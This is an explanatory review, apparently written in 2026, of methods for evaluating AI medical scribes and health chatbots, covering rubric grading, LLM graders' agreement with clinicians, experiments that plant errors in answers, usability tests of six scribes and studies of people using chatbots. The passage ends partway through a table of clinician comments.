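In a 45-question survey that Canvas ran after the testing, the rubric authors were fairly happy with the method. Their median confidence that the rubrics captured what a correct note should contain was 4 out of 5, and their median trust in such a system for evaluating a tool before launch was 8 out of 10. They spent a median of 18 minutes on each case, but long psychiatric conversations and cancer cases with complicated treatment took longer.

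Rubric writers had the most consistent trouble with treatment plans. Changes in medication, follow-up visits and orders for scans depend on details of the case that are hard to reduce to a sentence beginning "Reward for". One writer told Shah and colleagues that "rubrics tended to be very generic and therefore not nuanced to some situations", mostly for plans. This is a problem because the plan is the part of the note that sets out what the next clinician should do.

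Keeping track of who said what was another difficulty. Doctors sometimes mention their own experiences to put a patient at ease, and the scribe could record the anecdote as the patient's history. A completeness criterion might reward this mistake because the words appear in the transcript. Authors also struggled with emotional content. If a patient says "I'm fine" in tears, the tears are important information for the doctor, but the transcript may include only the words. A criterion such as "Reward for capturing the patient's distress" then leaves the grader to guess how distressed the patient was.

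The study has limits beyond its single product, company funding and narrow focus on documentation fidelity. Only 4.4% of the cases were of high acuity, the category for the most severe illness, so the benchmark is a weak guide to how the scribe handles emergencies. The synthetic cases were also not very lifelike. Clinicians who didn't know a transcript's source recognized 86% of the synthetic ones, partly because the speakers took turns so neatly. Several generations of models have appeared since o3. Newer ones may well write better rubrics, but if they also write better notes, the ceiling effect will get worse.

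### Newer checks on model graders

Canvas's acceptance test evaluates the rubric and the grader together. Other researchers have tested graders more directly, by asking physicians and a model whether the same text meets the same criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, which covers 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many of them, but agreement varied widely between tasks.

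*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Three physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics judged whether answers to clinical questions met each criterion, making 1,296 judgements in all. The automated grader matched their majority vote 94.5% of the time (kappa 0.86). Agreement was lowest on whether an answer had applied the medical evidence properly (kappa 0.70).

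Results on OpenAI's HealthBench are weaker. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, used F1, which combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1. English-language graders reached about 0.67 against physicians' labels. The physicians reached only 0.73 against each other, so a grader that perfectly copied one physician would have scored about the same against the others.

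*PatientAgentBench* (2026) found something similar for AI agents that talk to patients. A panel of models came within one point of clinicians' marks 79–93% of the time, depending on the quality being graded, while clinicians came within one point of each other 63–93% of the time. Matching human agreement is a sensible minimum for a grader, but it is easy to achieve on questions where clinicians disagree, such as how helpful the agent was. Counting marks one point apart as agreement makes it even easier.

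Graders do worst when they have to decide whether something is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether models could separate medical chatbots' complete answers from incomplete ones, using clinicians' judgement as the standard. On one set of answers, the best combination of model and prompt had an AUC of 0.56, meaning that it would score a random complete answer above a random incomplete one 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness when they removed facts from visit notes.

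Canvas's rubrics include a compulsory completeness criterion, "Reward for covering all the clinically relevant facts", which requires the grader to work out what those facts are and then notice which are absent. A specific criterion, such as "Reward for recording the fever", already names the fact to check. The specific criteria are therefore probably more trustworthy than the compulsory one, though the published scores combine them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends validating a model grader separately on each criterion, which would show whether this is true.

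The clinicians' labels can also be wrong. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked 40 notes from a public benchmark against the transcripts, sentence by sentence, and marked 44 sentences as unsupported. A reviewer then went through every case where a model had disagreed with them, and the number rose to 102. Against the revised labels, the model's F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.72, although its verdicts had not changed. The reviewer could see those verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from deferring to them. The research team also works for Suki, which sells an AI scribe. Still, the example shows that a grader's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on how carefully the humans read.

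### Scores and users' ratings

Another reason to trust a rubric might be that it predicts which notes users like. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, used comments about some 22,000 visits to write 25 yes-or-no questions about the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and what to do next. Most of the team worked at Abridge, another scribe company. In 109 pairs of notes compared by experts, the preferred note scored higher on average. A ten-question checklist that a model wrote without seeing any comments did not reliably distinguish the preferred notes from the others. So asking users what bothers them before writing the criteria has some value.

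The checklist questions also predicted users' star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for the ten-question version. However, the predictions were based on which questions a user's comment touched on, not on scores for the note itself. A user who writes that the plan is missing will probably give a low rating, so one can guess the rating without grading the note.

In a more direct test, Gupta and colleagues derived criteria from users' complaints, had a model apply them to 1,446 notes from real visits, and compared the results with clinicians' ratings from 1 to 5. They did not show the model the ratings or the comments. The average number of defects fell with each step up in rating. But the correlation for individual notes was only −0.15, so a note's defects would hardly help predict its rating. Even notes rated 5 left out about 21% of the facts that a model had extracted from the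 conversation, and about 6% of their sentences lacked support.

The link between rubric scores and clinicians' judgement was no better for specific complaints. When a clinician's comment named a type of defect, such as an omission, the matching check generally found no more of that defect in that note than in others. The model's checks for misplaced text found 13% of the passages that clinicians had marked as being in the wrong section, and only 24% of what the checks flagged matched a clinician's mark.

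Several things could weaken the correlation. The ratings were optional and came from one site, and a clinician may reasonably forgive a missing fact that doesn't affect the patient's care. The team excluded comments about the software and its interface from the comparison, but most ratings had no comment. A clinician who gave two stars because the recording froze, but didn't say so, would have been counted as disliking the note.

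## Experiments that plant errors in answers graded by rubric

When clinicians disagree about a note, it is hard to tell whether a rubric has missed something. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting a known error into an answer and checking whether the score falls. Farrow, Li and colleagues did this with three medical benchmarks in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). The most common result on all three was no change in the score.

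### HealthBench and its relatives

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, mostly from the patient's side. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for China, reports that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench's rubrics, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer shouldn't do. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, divided by the positive points available. Good marks on one criterion can therefore make up for bad marks on another, and an error lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

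About 86% of the criteria each apply to only one question. The rest come from a set of 34 that physicians wrote in advance. They attached a criterion from this set to a question when enough physicians thought it was relevant.

HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks from clinicians, who ask for help with treatment decisions, medical evidence and paperwork. Some of the paperwork is note-writing, so this benchmark is the closest to an AI scribe's job. Its rubrics are short, with about two criteria per task.

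The third benchmark, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), uses questions from online medical communities. A language model turned verified physicians' replies into criteria, about six per case. Two physicians who checked a sample approved 91% and 96% of the criteria. The automated grader agreed less with the physicians' verdicts (F1 of 0.76) than the physicians did with each other (0.89).

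None of the three benchmarks tests a scribe on a recorded visit, but the experiment is useful here because they score text much as Canvas does.

### How the errors got into the answers

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models then judged which of 13 error types each answer could contain, since an answer that mentions no drugs can't have a wrong dose. Where both agreed that an error type was possible, another model edited the answer to add it. This model didn't see the rubric, so it couldn't deliberately target or avoid the criteria.

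Software checked that each edit was small. An edit that introduced a wrong dose, for example, could remove at most six tokens (words or pieces of words) and add at most six. Another model checked that the error was of the right type, could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. Edits that failed were retried once. This left 1,921 pairs of answers from a 500-question sample of HealthBench, 1,723 from HealthBench Professional and 2,700 from LiveMedBench. Each benchmark's usual grader scored the two answers in each pair separately, using that benchmark's rubric.

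The team asked 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) whether the planted errors could alter a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers assessed each of 117 HealthBench pairs, nine for each error type. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews and agreed with each other on 69.2% of the pairs.

In one pair, the edit changed the suggested painkiller for a child's ear infection from acetaminophen or ibuprofen to aspirin. Both reviewers said yes, and one cited the risk of Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition linked to aspirin in children. In another pair, the edit added a made-up registry of 15,000 cases to support a true statistic about hair transplants. The physiotherapist thought this would change nothing, but the doctor thought the patient might be more likely to consent.

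Reviewers disagreed mostly about this sort of error. They agreed on only 36% of pairs with invented evidence, false confidence, an extra diagnosis or excessive urgency, compared with 84% of the other pairs. For pairs with a wrong dose or a wrong threshold, reviewers always answered yes.

### Paired AUROC

Farrow and colleagues summarized the results with the paired AUROC. A pair is a win if the original answer scores higher than the one with the planted error, a loss if it scores lower, and a tie if the scores are equal. A tie counts as half a win:

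Paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

With 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses in 100 pairs, the paired AUROC is (30 + 60/2) / 100, or 0.60. It would be 1 if the original always scored higher, and 0.5 if the rubric were no better than chance.

Sixty wins, no ties and 40 losses would also give 0.60, but that rubric's scores would change with every error, often in the wrong direction, while the first rubric's scores mostly don't change. The tie rate is therefore worth reading alongside the 0.60.

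| Benchmark | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench Professional, the benchmark that includes documentation, did worst. In that benchmark, 93% of the planted errors did not lower the rubric score. Each task has about two criteria, so an error often violates none of them.

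### Which errors the rubrics caught

The next table gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 error types. It omits failing to ask for necessary information, which had only six pairs. The last column comes from a separate analysis in which three models judged whether any of the criteria written for each question concerned the altered content.

| Error | What the edited answer does | Wins | Ties | No relevant criterion |
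|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends something unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Over-triage | Urges immediate care without need | 46.6% | 41.8% | 47% |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% | 35% |
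| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | 31.3% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Overgeneralization | Stretches a finding to a wider group | 20.3% | 69.7% | 64% |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong dose, frequency or schedule | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds an unsupported condition | 19.0% | 66.8% | 80% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites a study or guideline that doesn't exist | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% |
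| Overconfidence | Presents a tentative claim as certain | 17.8% | 72.6% | 79% |
| Threshold error | Gives the wrong cut-off for taking action | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% |

The original answer scored higher than the altered one in most pairs for only three error types: under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications. Wrong doses and thresholds usually left the score unchanged, although the reviewers had all agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. The error types ranked in a similar order on HealthBench and LiveMedBench, so the pattern isn't specific to one set of rubrics.

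The last column explains much of this. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that urgency will matter and write a criterion for it, but can't list every number that a model might include in a long answer. If the rubric rewards recommending paracetamol but has no criterion for the dose, an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose still earns the points.

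Writing the number into the rubric helps, but less than one might hope. Criteria that concerned the altered dose had an AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.511 for the shared, generic criteria. For thresholds, the figures were 0.638 and 0.501. The original and altered answers may still tie on a relevant criterion if the grader misapplies it or if neither answer meets it.

Adding criteria doesn't solve the problem. HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but their AUROC was no higher, because the extra criteria turned ties into losses as well as wins. Criteria unrelated to the planted error performed at chance for every error type, and they gave the grader more opportunities to score the two answers differently for irrelevant reasons.

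### How much depends on the grader

Some of the losses are probably noise of this kind. When the team graded the same HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% changed between win, tie and loss. The overall AUROC only rose from 0.594 to 0.598, so the main finding is much more reliable than the verdict on any one answer.

HealthBench's grader was GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and a better model might catch more of the planted errors. On a second set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.608, compared with 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference was large for unsupported extra diagnoses, where Gemini reached 0.780 and GPT-4.1 only 0.512. But ties were still the most common outcome with all three graders, and none did much better than chance on wrong thresholds.

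*Health-SCORE* (2026) found more reassuring results about graders. Switching from GPT-4.1 to o3 did not change its conclusions about HealthBench, and one system's average accuracy score was 0.686 with GPT-4.1 and 0.688 with o3. This is compatible with the earlier result because averages over many answers can agree closely even when the graders disagree about individual answers, and both graders can miss the same error if the rubric never mentions it.

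Errors were also easier to detect when the original answer was weaker. The AUROC was 0.664 for answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, and 0.608 for answers from o3. Answers from o3 were more than twice as long, and length accounted for roughly 35–43% of the differences between answer models. This is a little worrying for anyone using rubrics to monitor a product, since the remaining errors may become harder to find as the product improves.

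### Why specific criteria help

Before using the three benchmarks, the team ran a smaller experiment on 490 pairs of answers from MedHallu, a collection of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a false but plausible one. The experiment used three kinds of rubric. The first was a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as whether the answer is medically accurate. For the second, a model wrote criteria for each question, but in fairly general terms. The third came from a system called RubricHub and had about 29 criteria per question, which named particular facts.

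General criteria leave the grader to supply the medical knowledge. On the hardest pairs, a small grader, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of only 0.397 with the general list, meaning it tended to prefer the false answer. With the RubricHub rubrics it reached 0.736, and GPT-4.1 rose from 0.641 to 0.792. GPT-4.1 did worse with the middle kind of rubric than with the fixed list, so writing a new rubric for each question isn't enough if the criteria remain vague.

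About 79% of the RubricHub criteria required a fact that one could look up. When the team removed them, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Removing that many criteria from any rubric would probably produce more ties, but among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the factual ones were also about twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one.

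The conditions favored the rubrics because RubricHub had access to the research abstract behind each question, which often revealed the correct answer. A simple model that checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics. A person who writes a scribe rubric from the transcript has a similar advantage, at least for what was recorded.

### Two remedies

As a first remedy, Farrow and colleagues named the error types in the rubric. They turned each of the 13 descriptions into a criterion with a 7-point penalty and had GPT-4.1 grade the HealthBench answers again. The grader now flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence, 86.4% of those with excessive urgency and 61.8% of those with treatment errors. It flagged only 30.8% of those with wrong doses, 16.7% of those with wrong thresholds and 2.2% of those with omissions.

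The grader did very well at detecting invented evidence, but it also rejected most of the real studies it was tested on. When the team replaced the fake studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader called 29 of them fabricated, in some cases because it treated the publication date as still in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. The criterion seems to have biased the grader against citations in general. Another criterion, for failing to seek information, flagged about 45% of the original answers. The approach also requires someone to know in advance which kinds of error to look for.

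The second remedy was to check facts by searching the web. A model split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, turned each claim into a search and judged whether the results supported it. The team tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The system picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases, and in 87.5% of those it found the claim unsupported. Overall, it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It was particularly good at catching invented evidence and wrong doses.

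But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct. If most are false alarms, a clinician reviewing them would waste a lot of time. The team considered a more careful fact-checker that split each answer into about 170 claims, but decided that verifying them all would be too expensive.

A checker could search the web to find out that a dose in a visit note is dangerous, but would need the recording of the visit to find out that the patient with stomach pain never said he had vomited.

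### Other tests of rubrics and graders

Several other experiments from 2026 help distinguish bad rubrics from bad grading. Farrow and colleagues describe one by Sharma, RubricRobustness, which also altered HealthBench answers. Scores changed a lot when an edit negated a sentence, but much less when it added irrelevant material. This fits the Oxford results. Reversing a statement is likely to break a criterion that requires it, while an addition can leave every expected statement in place.

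*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested graders and took the criteria as given. A model was shown an instruction, a response and one criterion, and decided whether the response met the criterion. The 3,486 examples concern following instructions in general, not medicine. On the harder examples, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 56%, GPT-4.1 scored 63% and o3 scored 85%. The team had selected these examples because four models disagreed on them. o3's score is inflated because o3 was one of two models whose agreement determined the correct answers. Even so, GPT-4.1's result suggests that some of the ties on HealthBench came from poor grading of a good criterion.

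Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged the rubrics instead of the answers. They started with 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks, and made 720 faulty versions by deleting, merging, duplicating or rewriting criteria. They call their list of nine faults RIFT. A statistical classifier identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time, and a language model did so 56.7% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier because it used measurements of how each rubric differed from its undamaged original, while the model read only one version. The model recognized undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time.

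The team found that deleting criteria from a rubric barely changed the ratings of how essential the remaining ones were. A reviewer who checks a rubric line by line may therefore approve every criterion without noticing that others are missing. The team also found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential requirements, but the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was a language model playing different personas.

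*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied RIFT to medical benchmarks. Five models judged, by majority vote, that the rubrics for 89.1% of the conversations in HealthBench Professional lacked a criterion for something the prompt called for. That would help explain why the benchmark's scores so rarely changed in response to the planted errors. The estimate is rough, because no clinician checked it and the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty.

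They also tested criteria that award full points for meeting "at least one" of several requirements. Splitting these into separate items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations affected, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. Grouping requirements this way therefore matters little for choosing between models, but it could matter more for detecting errors, since an answer that meets two of the requirements would keep all its points even if a serious error made it fail one of them.

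### Planting faults in a session

All 13 error types in the Oxford experiment are changes to text, so it doesn't test problems that can leave the note unchanged, such as a missing Stop button or a late draft. It adds evidence about faults that do reach the text, where rubrics mostly caught the errors their writers had anticipated. Someone who writes criteria after reading a transcript and a few finished notes will probably think of a missing fever, but is less likely to think of a paragraph that disappears when a clinician copies the note into the chart.

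None of these studies planted a workflow fault. The closest is PhysicianBench, which tests agents working in an EHR, though no clinician uses the software in it. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a run succeeds only if it passes both software checks on the workflow and a rubric for reasoning and documentation, so an agent that writes a good note but never places the order should fail.

The Oxford method would adapt fairly easily to a scribe. Researchers could record whole visits, have clinicians write rubrics from the full recordings, and then run each visit through the scribe twice, once normally and once with a single fault, such as a recording that stops two minutes early or a chunk of audio that the software processes twice. They could also score the notes from the shortened recordings again, using rubrics written from the shortened transcripts, to measure how much of the loss then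 goes undetected.

Computing can be affordable, since the Oxford team spent $1,136 on model access for its work on the three benchmarks. Recording the visits and paying clinicians to write the rubrics would cost far more.

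## Laboratory tests of whole products and of people using them

Planting errors in a text shows whether its score falls, but someone has to try a scribe to find out whether it is awkward to use. Researchers in Toronto tried six scribes, and researchers in Oxford compared language models working alone with ordinary people using the same models.

### Six scribes, four recordings

Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (July 2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six scribes that family doctors in Ontario could buy, identified only by the numbers 1 to 6. Four researchers played each scribe the same four recorded consultations between a family doctor and a person acting as the patient. The recordings came from the website of a Canadian certification exam, along with transcripts, case notes and physicians' notes that the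 team could check each scribe's work against.

The team's framework has 12 items covering usability, technical performance and note quality. Where suitable, the researchers rated each item 1 (poor), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent), using definitions they had set in advance. The rating for the note averages scores for seven qualities, such as accuracy and conciseness, much as the PDQI-9 does. The researchers rated the products separately and then settled their differences in weekly meetings, so the published ratings don't show how often they disagreed.

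| Scribe | Note quality | EHR integration | Moving the note to the EHR | Steps and time to launch | Wait for the note | Interruptions | Several speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Excellent | Good | 5 steps, 10 s | 42 s | Excellent | Good |
| 2 | Excellent | Poor | Good | 7 steps, 14 s | 54 s | Good | Poor |
| 3 | Excellent | Excellent | Good | 6 steps, 26 s | 43 s | Excellent | Good |
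| 4 | Good | Poor | Good | 6 steps, 15 s | 100 s | Good | Good |
| 5 | Good | Excellent | Excellent | 4 steps, 12 s | 32 s | Good | Poor |
| 6 | Good | Good | Poor | 4 steps, 7 s | 21 s | Poor | Good |

Note quality wasn't much of a guide to the rest of the product. All six products wrote good or excellent notes, although all of them left things out and at least one turned a Colles fracture (a broken wrist) into a "dog fracture". A buyer who looked only at note quality would choose scribe 2 over scribe 5, but scribe 2 had poor EHR integration and users had to copy and paste each note, while users of scribe 5 could drag the note into the chart with a single click. A doctor with a full clinic might well prefer scribe 5, even with its slightly worse notes. Scribes 1 and 3 were excellent on both notes and integration, so there is no general trade-off.

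The workflow ratings are also less useful to someone choosing a product than the descriptions of how each scribe worked. Scribes 1 to 4 got "good" for moving the note, even though users had to switch between two windows and paste it into the EHR by hand. Scribes 1 and 3 could import the patient's details and schedule from several EHRs, but users still had to transfer the finished note back manually. Scribe 5 got "excellent" for integration, although it opened inside only one EHR and exchanged no data with it.

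Launch times, which exclude typing a password, differed by about 19 seconds between the fastest and slowest products. The wait for a note could matter more. After a 15-minute consultation, scribe 4 took 79 seconds longer than scribe 6 to produce the note, which adds up to 26 minutes over 20 visits if the doctor waits each time. A doctor who uses the wait to wash their hands and fetch the next patient loses much less time.

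The team also played versions of the recordings with added noise, interruptions and extra speakers. All six scribes ignored typing and rustling paper. Scribe 6, the fastest, included information from an interruption in the patient's note. Scribes 2 and 5 often failed to distinguish more than two speakers and attributed a third person's words to the patient. That could be a serious problem for a doctor whose patients often bring a parent or carer, yet scribe 2 kept its "excellent" for notes because the framework rates this ability separately. (The paper is inconsistent about scribe 3. It gives the product "excellent" for handling interruptions, but the text says that only scribe 1 kept them out of the transcript.)

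### What expert inspection can find

This method includes usability inspection, in which specialists work through a product to find problems themselves instead of watching its users. The best-known form is heuristic evaluation, in which they compare the product with a list of principles such as Nielsen's. Ha and colleagues adapted items on user control, flexibility, design and help from existing tools of this kind.

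Inspection is cheap, puts no patients at risk and gives every product the same task. It is good at finding faults visible to anyone who looks, such as manual copying, a missing mobile version or too many steps. The Toronto team also found that users of these scribes had to save one patient's note before starting the next.

However, inspectors find faults only in the parts they try. All six scribes got "good" for ease of restarting, but the published ratings have no item for pausing or stopping. A researcher who plays a 15-minute recording from beginning to end has little reason to pause, and could easily miss a fault like Hyperscribe's missing Stop button. The test would expose the fault if someone thought to add "pause, then finish" to the list of tasks.

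The laboratory test also left out many things that make a scribe hard to use. The internet connection was reliable, nobody forgot to press Start, and no patient was waiting outside. The researchers could count the clicks needed to copy a note, but clinicians' complaints from daily use are better evidence of how much the copying bothers them.

The ratings are now old. At the time, most of the six products relied on speech recognition and language software tuned for documentation, and some vendors were only beginning to add large language models. Their notes may be better today, but a better model alone would not remove the copying, because that depends on the connection between the scribe and the EHR.

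### The same models with and without people

Ha and colleagues tested products without their usual users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what happened when users were added. The study was a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It covers chatbots that give medical advice, so its numbers don't apply to scribes, but it is one of the clearest tests of whether a model that scores well on its own still does well when people use it.

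Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, in one of which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

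The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant did up to two scenarios, for a total of 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

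| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and picked the best course of action less than 44.2% of the time, even though a model on its own got 95% of cases right. The control group, which used a search engine, did about as well at picking the course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

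### What went wrong in the conversations

The middle row of the table shows that the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, which suggests that they weren't getting all the information. When they did mention one, users often left it out of their answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One user seemed to hold back information on purpose to test the model's suggestions against it.

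The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which weren't central to the case. Another recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one reply correctly advised emergency care and the other told the user to lie down in a dark room.

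Users also had trouble recognizing the right condition, even though the models often suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg objects to the comparison, calling the high scores for the models alone somewhat misleading because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her objection is fair, since the models received complete cases written by doctors, which real patients don't provide. It is also a good reason to distrust such scores as a guide to how well the models work in actual use.

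During the study's data collection, some models timed out before replying, a workflow failure that led the researchers to replace 98 participants. Replacing them was sensible in a study of how people use a model's advice, but an evaluation of the whole product would need to count their sessions.

### Can a benchmark or a simulated user predict the result?

Bean and colleagues tried two ways to predict how people would do with the models. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, on the conditions in their scenarios. Scores on these questions were largely unrelated to the results with people. Models usually passed, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

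The second was to have a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the course of action. Their results only weakly predicted in which scenarios people would struggle to choose what to do, and didn't predict at all in which they would struggle to name conditions.

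A simulated doctor could help an AI scribe's developers find crashes, but it may not show them where real doctors would get confused.

### Do newer models close the gap?

The three models date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the study's authors says research on newer versions suggests the same problems remain. But nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment with current models, and related evidence from 2026 is mixed.

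*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without users to check an earlier report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. With one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 runs with the letter format and in all 25 with free answers.

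Free text did not always help. On the original study's four emergency cases, six models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt and 50% of the time in free text. All of those free-text failures were advice to see a doctor the same day, which ranked below emergency care on the scale. But 60% of the free-text answers included advice to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient was asked to check or report. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the patient would check, or how the model would respond. So the scores of newer models depend heavily on the format of the test, and they don't show how well people would do when using the models.

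In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google team had 13,917 people describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot in the Fitbit app. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information by asking set questions or keeping the conversation going for longer, and on average they were about 28% more accurate than the first. All five used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash (now an old one), so the improvement came from how the product conducted the conversation.

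This result suggests a remedy for half of the problem that Bean and colleagues found, because the model gets more of the information it needs. Breda and colleagues counted a case as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one that the person later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. They did not measure whether users could pick the right diagnosis from the list, which is where many of Bean's participants went wrong.

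Researchers in Lahore plan to enrol 220 people in a trial comparing a standard GPT-4o chat with a version that asks questions first and then sets out the possible conditions, their likelihood and a recommended action, according to a copy of the trial's registration, Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*. Because both groups use the same model, any difference should come from the interface. The trial is due to finish in July 2027. A Chinese trial comparing DeepSeek with a search engine, described in Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, is closer to a repeat of the original comparison.

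Clinicians may get more out of a model than the public does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a model's help. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. A doctor using a scribe could similarly remember the visit correctly but trust a mistaken draft. A score for the draft would reflect the mistake but not whether the doctor would have caught it.

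### Imaginary patients and single sessions

Bean's participants had no symptoms and passed on details from a written description. This may be easier than describing real pain, because the words are already there, or harder, because they didn't know what the pain felt like. They also had little to lose from a wrong answer. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which examined how models handle simulated medical conversations, acknowledges that the lower stakes may have dampened people's emotional responses. A frightened patient might give more detail or might stop reading after the first alarming word.

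Studies can reduce this problem by recruiting people with real needs and asking them about the experience. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated all three similarly high for safety and appropriateness. Participants who had one of the two structured versions more often felt prepared and wanted to use the tool again. The clinicians also rated those versions as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, so a text review could detect part of the difference, but only if its criteria covered such qualities. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before they could know whether the preparation helped at the appointment.

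An equivalent test of a scribe would have clinicians use the product with actors as patients, while a phone rings, a relative joins the conversation and the next patient arrives early. Researchers could record the screen and compare the chart entry with what the actor said. This should quickly expose a missing Stop button and drafts that arrive too late to check. An afternoon's test couldn't show whether, after a month, doctors learn to work around the faults or stop using the scribe.

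## What clinicians report in their own words

Clinicians who use a scribe every day can find faults that nobody thought to test for. Hyperscribe lets them type comments during or after a session, and Canvas collected 107 comments between September and December 2025 from practices that had adopted Hyperscribe early. These comments are live feedback, meaning comments or ratings that people give while using a tool with real patients.

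### The 107 comments

Shah and colleagues sorted the comments into five themes. Some comments fitted more than one theme, so the counts add up to 116.

| Theme | Comments | Share of the 107 | What users described | Outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
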